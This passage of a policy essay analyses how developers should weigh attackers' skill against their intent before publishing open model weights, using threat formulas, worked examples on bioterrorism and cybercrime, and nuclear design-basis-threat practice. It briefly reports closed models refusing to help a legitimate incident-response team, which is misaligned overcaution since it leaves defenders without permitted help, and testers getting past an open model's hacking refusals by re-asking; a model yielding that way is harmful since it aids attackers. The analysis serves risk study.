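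Comparing a new model with other open models also lets small increases in risk add up if every developer does it. Suppose each release raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the models already available, and each developer considers that acceptable. After five releases the chance has risen from 2% to 7%, although no single release looked dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold avoids this by keeping 2021 as its baseline. OpenAI's policy does let it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

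Wallace and colleagues did not need to estimate how many people would misuse the model. If a model gives almost no uplift even to a well-funded attacker and the novices who copy that attacker's work, it adds almost no expected harm, however many people misuse it. Capability tests alone can therefore be enough to justify a release. A model that gives substantial uplift is harder to judge by these tests alone, because the harm then depends on how many people would use it to attack.

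The study can fairly be called a worst-case estimate for the summer of 2025, but people who have the weights can keep applying new training methods and better tools to them. OpenAI says it regards any single test as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in actual use. It can retest a closed model and tighten the safeguards, but it could not recall the copies of gpt-oss if a later test showed that the company had been wrong.

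### Releases and rules in 2026

Few open-weight developers have published anything as detailed. Zhang writes that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that release open-weight models, have largely stayed out of public discussion of the attackers they worry about. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. According to Zhang, it was among the best models of any kind at searching and browsing the web. None of the three companies was among the twelve developers with published safety policies in April.

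A company may test for misuse without saying so, and Zhang suggests only that these developers may lack a strategy as well as public descriptions of one. But outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot considered the same attackers as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, or what result would have led it to keep the weights private. Several companies that have released open-weight models, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, do have published policies.

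Governments have mostly let companies choose which attackers to consider. In *Public Safety*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explained that publishing weights could increase the risk from biological and other weapons by giving access to a wider range of actors, including some who could not develop such models themselves. But the agency recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open weights at that stage.

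According to Zhang, legal requirements in mid-2026 mainly concerned disclosure. California and the European Union required developers of advanced models to document and publish information about how they manage risk, but did not prescribe particular technical measures. Zhang also says that government bodies in the United States and Britain have recognized withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have not clearly explained when to use it.

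*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes filling that gap with degrees of openness that depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk." Developers could share more capable models under suitable conditions, and would restrict access "when credible threats to misuse exist." To apply that test, someone would have to decide what makes a threat credible, which depends on more than an attacker's skill and budget.

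## Which of the rule's reasons hold for publishing model weights?

A developer that judges a release only by attackers' skill and resources can cite the four reasons military planners gave for ignoring intentions: motives are hard to see, they can change before a country has built a defense, adversaries lie, and too little preparation is worse than too much. Most of these reasons apply to published weights, in some ways better than they applied to Soviet bombers. But the planners also relied on three facts that they rarely needed to mention and that are different for a developer. Their adversary built its own weapons, they knew who the adversary was, and too much caution led mostly to extra spending and perhaps an arms race.

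### Motives that nobody can see

Planners believed they could observe an adversary's capabilities more easily than its motives. With open weights, the motives are almost completely hidden, because nobody can tell from a download why someone wanted the model. The developer of a closed model can at least look for suspicious requests. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described groups it had observed abusing its models, and tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. Nobody can keep such records on people who run a model on their own machines.

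In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an essay from mid-2026, Saxe says attackers care about this difference. To use a closed model, they had to set up fake accounts and coax the model into helping, and the provider's logs could still expose their goals and targets later. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep many of them away until the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Attackers could run that model privately on eight high-end chips, and Saxe considered it good enough for long hacking jobs. This is plausible, but Saxe infers it from attackers' incentives and gives no figures for how many had held back.

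Another of the planners' reasons, that an adversary may disguise its intentions, hardly applies to open weights. A criminal who wants help from a closed model may pretend to be a security tester, but someone downloading open weights does not have to explain why they want them.

Closed providers can also misread users' motives, even when they see exactly what those users ask for. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the company's response team tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first used closed models, which mistook it for an attacker and refused to help because its requests contained real attack commands. It finished the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2.

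So the premise is stronger for open weights than for closed models, where a developer has some evidence about intent and would need a reason to ignore it. But the premise also assumes that capabilities are easy to measure. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

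### A capability that nobody can take back

Motives can change faster than a country can arm, so Austria had more reason than Britain to prepare before it knew what its neighbors wanted. A developer of a closed model is more like Britain, because it can wait until a customer turns hostile and then withdraw access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers permanently lose the ability to withdraw access when they release weights.

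Platforms such as Hugging Face can still remove a model after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual attackers, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Governments can also restrict other things that attackers need. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

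A developer can delay publication to give defenders a head start. OpenAI published the largest version of its GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 only eleven days after opening hosted access. What matters is how much defenders accomplish in that time. Commey gives a formula for the probability that selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model elsewhere and before the developer publishes:

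P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The formula assumes both rates stay constant. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time. A longer head start would hardly help, because attackers usually find a substitute first. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

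How long defenders need depends on the kind of attack. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while building a defense would take years even in the best case. The argument from lead time is therefore strongest for biological weapons.

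Supporters of release can reply that people who download a model cannot always run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3, which few amateurs have. The hardware requirement gives society some time, but not reliably, because others can make smaller versions of a published model and rent them out. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to strong open models much as they already sell malware.

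### When one mistake is worse than the other

For a developer, withholding a harmless model is like preparing for an attack that never comes, and publishing a dangerous one is like being unprepared for an attack that does. In the threshold test, C is now the benefit people lose if the developer withholds the model, and L is the damage from an attack.

Suppose a release would bring 100 units of benefit but might enable an attack that does 100,000 units of harm. Withholding is better if the release raises the chance of that attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the worst likely result is instead extra fraud that does 400 units of harm, withholding is better only if the release raises the chance of that result by more than 25 percentage points. A developer worried about a pandemic can therefore be right to withhold a model with little evidence about attackers' motives, but one worried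 about fraud needs a reasonable estimate of how much extra fraud there would be. Attacks on hospitals or power grids fall in between, depending on how long the damage lasts.

The best reply is that withholding models could also lead to disaster. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google and many other companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since attackers can breach them too and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

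If they are right, publishing and withholding both have terrible worst cases, so a developer cannot simply choose the option whose worst case is less terrible. But the argument is stronger for having good open models in general than for publishing any particular dangerous one. Withholding one model will rarely determine whether a few companies come to control AI, although it might if every developer withheld theirs.

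### Supplying a capability instead of facing one

The Soviet Union built its own bombers, and Washington had to decide how to defend against them. A developer that publishes weights supplies part of the attacker's capability, so its decision is more like a government's choice about whether to sell bombers than about how to defend against them. The capabilities rule can help a defender decide what to protect, but it was never meant for deciding whom to sell to. A seller would naturally ask who the buyers were and what they wanted.

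Defenders have to prepare for everything a group can do, but a developer's decision to publish weights changes only the risk that the model adds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk. Developers therefore need to know what attackers could do without the model. A planner counting enemy bombers could mostly ignore this kind of baseline.

Assuming the worst about intentions led military planners to buy too many missiles, but it has more extreme results for a supplier. A supplier who treats everyone capable of an attack as an attacker could never publish anything that would help an attacker, which would rule out many chemistry textbooks and programming tools.

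In one respect, though, a supplier's caution is easier to defend. A company that keeps its weights private does not threaten anyone, so the security dilemma mostly disappears.

The developer can also change what it supplies, whereas a planner had no influence over the design of Soviet bombers. For example, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that this works ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defenses added after training, though it may remove useful abilities.

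Supporters of open release point out that publishing a model helps defenders as well as attackers. Microsoft and the other signatories of a letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect and simulate attacks. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wants developers to test this before release. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and that experts in early polling lean toward an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

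The evidence on whether hacking favors attackers is mixed. Saxe is alarmed by GLM-5.2, but also says that defenders have fixed the flaws found by leading models far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. That is a reason to give defenders strong models, but many of them could use closed models. The case that attackers have the advantage is stronger in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

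### A known rival and a crowd of strangers

A developer that assumes the worst about everyone who downloads a model will be wrong about nearly all of them, whereas a commander who assumes the worst about a known enemy can be wrong only about that enemy.

Release also affects different people differently. Commey divides them into sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, opportunistic attackers, who act mainly when it is cheap and easy, and defenders. The sophisticated adversaries may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign one. In Commey's illustrative figures, they have about a 61% chance of finding an adequate substitute within a year, and defenders have about a 50% chance. If opportunistic attackers have almost no chance, publishing the weights raises each group's chance of having the capability after a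 year as follows:

| Group | Without publication | With publication | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | 100% | About 100 points |

On these figures, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays the most capable attackers. This is a serious objection to judging a release by what the strongest attacker could do with it. But opportunistic attackers gain most from publication, and the harm they do depends on how many there are and how motivated they are. Capability tests measure neither. If defenders instead found substitutes quickly and sophisticated adversaries found them slowly, publication would help the adversaries more.

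Refusals that a skilled user can remove are useless against the kind of enemy the planner prepares for, but among a crowd of users they may still stop some casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many ordinary users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Current safeguards do not look like much of a deterrent, though. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder in August 2026, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance.

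A supporter of the capabilities rule could answer that a large enough group will always include some people with bad intentions. That is probably true, but it is a claim about intentions, and the size of the danger depends on how many such people there are.

### What caution costs

When a developer withholds weights too readily, other people bear most of the loss. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so universities and small companies can study and adapt them only if someone else publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites adapting models to minority languages and to writing medical notes as examples. Published weights also let users keep sensitive data on their own computers. AISI adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights.

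Critics of open release accept much of this. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a blanket ban on open weights. The dispute is mainly about models that are both very useful and dangerous.

Defenders can lose useful help if model weights are not published. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face's response team, it turned to a strong open model, which also let it keep the evidence, including details of stolen credentials, away from outside companies. But defenders could get such help without developers publishing weights to everyone. Commey suggests that incident responders could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers could offer them emergency access. These options would suit large, established organizations better than an unvetted volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

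A developer may also have reasons to overstate or understate these downsides. A company that sells access to a closed model protects its revenue by withholding the weights, so it may restrict the model more than is good for society. If a developer wants its model to become an industry standard, it may publish too readily, because other people will bear most of the damage from misuse.

Withholding a model can send users to another supplier, even if it does not provoke a rival to arm. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones of its own, since otherwise it will leave open models to China. This is a good argument for publishing a model that people would use instead of a riskier one, but not for publishing a model that would be the most dangerous one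 available.

### When an equal model is already public

Suppose that a hostile state already has a model as good as the one a developer is considering for release. Withholding the new model then leaves the state's capability as it was but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey shows that publishing with safeguards is better in this case if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

where Δb is the yearly gain in general benefits, Δh is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent each year, Δm is the added yearly harm from opportunistic attackers, ΔI is the one-time expected cost of being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the discount rate.

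For example, let Δb be 30, Δh 20, Δm 35 and ΔI 100, with a discount rate of 10%. The left side is 15 and the right side is 10, so the developer should publish. If Δm, the harm from opportunistic attackers, rises to 45, the left side falls to 5 and the developer should not publish. The state's own attacks do not appear in the calculation because they are the same whether or not the developer publishes. Even when the most capable attacker has an equal model, the decision depends on the number of less capable people who would misuse the new one.

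It can be hard to establish whether an equal model exists. In June 2026 SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos, the model Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners, at finding specific software flaws. But CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a wider range of hacking skills and concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI put it about four months behind the leading closed models on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. A security team looking for flaws might therefore consider GLM-5.2 a substitute for Mythos, but an attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion would not.

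Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. By August Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. A developer that had withheld a similar model in June would have gained only a few months. The value of those months depends on how many systems defenders repaired in the meantime.

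DeepSeek had no published safety policy in April, but the one it published on 3 December 2026 centers on this kind of comparison. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will test models without their external safeguards and rate them separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best open model in an area is rated L1 and can follow the standard release procedure. One that matches or beats the best open model is rated L2 and needs further analysis and approval from an ethics committee. One that matches the leading closed models is rated L3, and DeepSeek will publish it only if it can document a safety margin.

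This is a sensible way to ask what a release would add, and DeepSeek also intends to weigh the benefits to defenders. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company thinks risk depends on a model's capabilities, its behavior, the resources available to it and where people use it.

But a model that is weaker than its competitors can still add danger by being cheap. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, but one long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2. The weaker model might be more useful to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets. Comparing test scores alone would give such a model the lowest rating.

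Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, publishing after a head start for defenders in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed came out best in 32%. Nobody has yet measured several of the quantities that decide the result, including how many people could attack only if the weights were public and how much harm they would do.

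| Premise of the capabilities rule | Verdict for open weights |
|---|---|
| Capabilities are easier to observe than motives | Holds better than for closed models, though capabilities are uncertain too |
| Motives can change before a defense is ready | Holds, most strongly for biological weapons |
| Adversaries lie about their aims | Matters little, because nobody asks downloaders for their aims |
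| Too little caution is worse than too much | Holds for mass-casualty attacks but is weak for common crime |
| The adversary builds its own capability | Fails, because the developer supplies part of it |
| The adversary is a known rival | Fails, because anyone can download the model |
| Too much caution costs money and may provoke a rival | Fails, because it costs research, defense and access, and may gain little if an equal model is public |

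## What do tiers without intent fail to count?

When a developer publishes weights to millions of strangers, intent amounts to the share of people in a tier who attempt an attack in a given year. Tiers defined only by capability omit this share, and often omit the number of people in each tier as well.

### Adding up the tiers

To estimate the harm that a release would add in a year, a developer can multiply four numbers for each tier and add up the results:

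added harm = sum over all tiers of (people × share who attempt × uplift × harm per success)

Here "people" means the possible attackers in a tier, counting a team as one. The share who attempt replaces intent in the threat formula.

The figures in this example are invented:

| Tier | Number | Share who attempt each year | Chance of success without and with the model | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
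| Novices | 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.01%, 0.1% | 0.009 |
| Trained individuals | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 5%, 15% | 0.010 |
| Well-resourced teams | 100 | 1 in a thousand | 50%, 60% | 0.010 |

Novices make ten attempts a year, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points. Trained individuals make one attempt every ten years, as do the teams, and for both the model raises that chance by ten percentage points. The model therefore adds almost the same number of successes in each tier, for a total of 0.029 a year, or about one every 35 years.

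If ten novices in a million attempted an attack instead of one, their contribution would rise to 0.09, about four-fifths of the new total. A tenfold increase in the rate for trained individuals or for teams would make that tier dominate instead, and the model's test results would be the same in every case.

A capability-only scale cannot show this, and it may not even identify which tier gains most from the model. The novices' chance of success rises tenfold, the trained individuals' threefold and the teams' by only a fifth. But the novices gain the least in percentage points, and the teams are still by far the most likely to succeed.

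### Estimates for viruses and cybercrime

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar calculation for one scenario, in which one to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti divided possible attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

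Righetti estimates that doctorate holders have a 0.35% yearly chance of carrying out an attack, against 0.1% for graduates, even though several times as many graduates could make a virus today. The chance is higher for doctorate holders because Righetti thinks that one who could make a virus is ten times as likely to try as a graduate who could, at 0.3 attempts per million people a year against 0.03. Judged on capability alone, the graduates would look like the larger danger.

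Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and could also help plan an attack. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the people who gain the ability belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody adds safeguards, though Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is about 1,000 to 305,000.

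*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides cyberattackers into five tiers. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. About 73% of this would come from the two lowest tiers, whose members mostly send fraudulent emails and spread common malware. A developer that tested only for sophisticated intrusions would miss most of the harm in this estimate.

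But the estimate does not establish that the lowest tiers matter most. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline numbers of attacks, success rates and losses so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime, and they call the dominance of the low tiers a modeling choice. They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI, although they think defenders' tools are most mature against these common attacks. If defenders canceled out all the added harm from the two lowest tiers, the more skilled tiers would still add about $18 billion.

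### How often people try

The main public record of attempts to use unconventional weapons is a database at START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that it lists 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which groups or individuals, mostly ideological, pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those involved a biological agent. Every biological attack or attempt recorded since 2011 used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person.

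Twenty-eight biological attacks in 35 years is 0.8 a year. To convert that to a share of people, an analyst has to decide who could have attempted an attack. Dividing by the world's population gives roughly one person in eight billion, while dividing by the 89,000 people who Righetti thinks could make a virus gives about nine in a million. Neither figure is a good estimate for an epidemic, because most people in the database had little relevant skill and were not trying to start one.

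The yearly numbers also depend heavily on a few organizations. Attacks surged with Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place near an ongoing insurgency. An average over 35 years does not show these surges. This matters most for a tier of a hundred teams, because one organization's decision can multiply the rate.

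Attempts that nobody detected are missing from the public record. START uses only public sources, and Binder thinks the United States is over-represented largely because its courts are more open. A person who fails in a home laboratory and gives up may leave no record, and police who stop a plot may not publicize it. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or about 0.3 a year, but some specialists strongly believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, the public count is too low by a factor of more than 30, more than enough to change which tier dominates in the example.

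The main database also leaves out most attacks with no ideological motive. START's separate, experimental database of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, lists 71 events that killed at least 64 people. Someone who poisons the public to hurt an employer should count in a developer's estimate as much as a terrorist does.

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with an infectious pathogen. If sophisticated biological attempts happened at a steady average of 0.1 a year and investigators detected all of them, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be about 5%. At 0.02 a year, it would be about 55%. An empty record is therefore good evidence against frequent attempts, but weak evidence against one every 50 years, and weaker still if some attempts go undetected.

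Because direct evidence is so scarce, Righetti also compared epidemic terrorism with other kinds of violence. Case studies of past plots suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. A comparison with plots to kill US presidents suggested 0.1, based on 32 attempts in 400 million person-years. That last figure looks much too low unless it covers only a small part of the population, because the whole United States accumulates that many person-years in little more than one year. The higher estimate therefore deserves less weight.

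### What forecasts and misuse reports add

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

These forecasts are of epidemics rather than attempts, so a fivefold rise in risk could mean that the same number of attackers became five times as likely to succeed, or that twice as many tried and each became two and a half times as likely to succeed. A developer deciding whether deterrence or better screening would help needs to know which. When the survey asked about attempts, the answers for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million people a year. Righetti suspected that some respondents had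 misunderstood the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts of a randomized trial of AI help for laboratory work with its results. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, did better than biosecurity and virology experts. But predicting a laboratory trial well doesn't prove that someone can predict how many people will attempt an attack. The forecasters also associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

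Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but official statistics count victims rather than attackers. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on the harm, since many victims never report a crime. Failed attempts are even less likely to be recorded, and one criminal may be behind thousands of complaints.

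Developers' misuse reports, such as Anthropic's from September 2026, come closer to counting attempts, but they cover only the people a company detects on its own service. Even among those detections, one person may open many accounts, and a suspicious question may never lead to an attack. A sharp rise in abuse of closed models would still be reason to expect more misuse of open-weight ones.

### Can a developer use a rate it barely knows?

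A defender of capability-only tiers could reply that numbers this poor should not affect a decision. Specialists in AI risk share some of this worry. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, modelers still lack outcomes to check their estimates against, and groups of experts disagree with one another. The participants also discussed using AI models to simulate experts. Simulations would be cheaper, but one that closely matched uncertain experts would be just as uncertain.

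However, the capability estimates are almost as uncertain as the intent estimates. Righetti's 90% range for the share of graduates who could make a virus runs from 0.1% to 4%, a factor of 40. The range for how many of them would try covers a factor of 100. Uncertainty is therefore nearly as good a reason to leave out skill as it is to leave out intent.

A developer that leaves out the attempt rate and ranks tiers only by size and uplift also isn't making a neutral comparison, because it is assuming that the same share of people in each tier would attack. In the invented example, this would put the novices' contribution at 900 times that of the teams, even though the teams contribute slightly more once attempt rates are included. It would be better to give an honest range of attempt rates for each tier, since nobody believes the rates are equal.

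### When a release changes who tries

The formula so far assumes that a release makes attempts more successful without making them more common. But people are more likely to try something that they expect to work. If the attempt rate changes too, the added successes in a tier are

people × (share who attempt with the model × chance of success with it − share who attempt without the model × chance of success without it)

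In the invented example, this changes which tier matters most:

| Tier | Attempts stay the same | Attempts double | Attempts rise in proportion to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.099 |
| Trained individuals | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Well-resourced teams | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.022 |

If attempts double in every tier, teams account for most of the added successes, because each extra attempt by a team has a 60% chance of success. A capability test would show that the model has a modest effect on these teams. If attempts instead rise in proportion to the chance of success, novices account for most of the added successes, because their chance has gone up tenfold.

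Righetti allowed for this effect by assuming that AI would double the attempt rate for everyone except doctorate holders. Without that assumption, Righetti's central figures multiply out to a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.7% instead of about 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase that Righetti attributes to AI therefore comes from more people trying, which no laboratory trial would have measured.

There is some evidence that difficulty puts people off unconventional weapons. Binder counts 32 plots with such weapons that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and at least 12 of them led to a plot with conventional weapons. Those plotters still wanted to attack, and some might have continued with unconventional weapons if they had had better help. Another obstacle is that an epidemic would also kill the attackers' own supporters. Righetti notes that COVID-19 did not seem to make the Islamic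 State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

In cybercrime, one person can also make more attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes in a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of model to several types of attack and generally finds that AI increases the total number of attacks, partly by letting attackers launch more and partly by encouraging people who would not otherwise have tried. The exception is espionage by the most capable state agencies, where the model predicts fewer attacks.

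If AI agents can carry out whole attacks by themselves, the number of attempts may depend more on how much computing power criminals can buy than on how many criminals there are. Anterola and colleagues think their estimate may be too low for this reason. Intent would still matter, because a person has to start the agents, but a few willing people could do damage that once took thousands of people.

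### When skill and motive go together

Multiplying a tier's average attempt rate by its average uplift gives the right number of added successes only if the people who attack are typical of their tier. Suppose the model raises the average novice's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, but the ten novices who attack each year all come from the most persistent tenth, whose chance rises by 0.5 points. The model then adds 0.05 successes a year, not the 0.009 calculated from the average. A trial with ordinary volunteers would measure the average correctly, but an estimate based on it would miss most of the added successes.

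Persistence is a likely source of this error, because people who want to succeed more tend to persist longer, and persisting makes success more likely. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for a year. Yet the expert survey implied that people who persist for at least a year would account for 63% of the graduates who succeed without AI. Zhang scores attackers on how long they pursue a goal, but the score doesn't show how many people are that determined.

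AI could weaken the link by helping people who would otherwise have given up after three to six months. There are many more of them than people who would have kept going anyway, so speeding up their work could add more successes.

The evidence on whether skilled people are more likely to attack is mixed. Righetti thinks they are, because they know more about what is possible and have a better chance of success. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a professional anthrax researcher. But Binder finds that attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. In START's records, 12 individuals each killed at least five people with chemical or biological weapons, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Both findings can be true, because unskilled people are so much more numerous that they could make up most attackers even if each skilled person were ten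 times as likely to attack. The records also lack information on education for 393 of the 541 people listed.

### When people change tiers

A model can also move people from one tier to another. Suppose it lets 1% of the 10 million novices in the example succeed as often as trained individuals who have the model. Those 100,000 people would double the size of the trained tier. At one attempt per million people a year, they would add about 0.015 successes a year, more than any tier added in the original example.

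A developer can count these people either as novices with a large uplift or as new members of the trained tier, but doing both would count the harm twice. The simplest solution is to assign people to tiers by what they could do without the model and keep them there throughout the calculation.

The developer still has to decide how often the newly capable people would attack. Righetti assumed that graduates with AI help would make 0.06 attempts per million people a year, still far below the 0.3 for doctorate holders. If they attacked as often as doctorate holders, Righetti's central figures would give a yearly epidemic risk of nearly 4% instead of about 1%. Which figure is more plausible depends on why doctorate holders are more likely to attack. If it is because they expect to succeed, AI could make graduates more likely to attack too, but it probably would not if the reason is access to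 a university laboratory or a grievance against an employer.

Tiers also go out of date even if nobody's education or budget changes. A "novice" who could only follow simple instructions in 2021 may now have free access to a model that can explain each step and correct mistakes, so a developer that keeps using the old success rate will misjudge what the next model adds. The harm per success can also change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes a measure of how far AI lets attackers move on to larger and possibly better-defended victims. A criminal who could previously extort only small businesses might become able to attack a hospital network, yet would stay in the same tier on a scale of education and money.

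## How could intent enter a release decision?

Several fields already have systems that weigh an attacker's motive along with skill and resources. Nuclear regulators and computer security staff mostly use motive to decide which attackers to prepare for, and then prepare for them even if they rarely strike. A developer deciding whether to publish a model also needs to know how often people will attempt an attack, because it has to compare the harm with the benefits everyone else would lose if the model were withheld.

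### The attackers a nuclear plant must stop

No nuclear plant can defend itself against every imaginable attack. Regulators therefore write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site must be able to stop. Governments can follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*.

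Officials start by collecting intelligence on possible attackers. The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each, including weapons, funding, motivation, persistence and willingness to die. Officials can then drop any group that could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation even if it tried. At this stage they must ignore the site's existing defenses, because the operator might later remove any that the official threat description did not seem to require.

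Officials consider motive only after they have assessed capability. They may exclude a capable group that has neither the motivation nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA urges caution. They should ask whether the damage would fit the group's aims and how good their evidence is, record their reasons, and reconsider the group if new information arrives. According to the IAEA, not knowing what a highly capable group wants is a reason to consider writing a design basis threat even for a less dangerous site.

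Officials sort the remaining groups into types. Each type must be a believable combination of traits rather than a collection of the most extreme ones. This limits how much safety margins pile up, which can inflate military estimates. Officials may then raise the assumed capabilities out of caution or lower them because of cost.

The IAEA's model threat covers the number of attackers, their weapons and tactics, and whether they are willing to kill or die, but not how often they are likely to attack. Intent helps determine which attackers a site must plan for, and the site must then be able to stop all of them. A nuclear plant can do this by hiring guards and still produce electricity, but a developer that withholds an AI model's weights gives up most of the benefit of publishing them.

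In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the design basis threat and tests plants with mock attacks. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the NRC revised the threat in 2003, after the September 11 attacks. NRC analysts based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. When considering which weapons to include, they looked at how often, where and why terrorists had used them.

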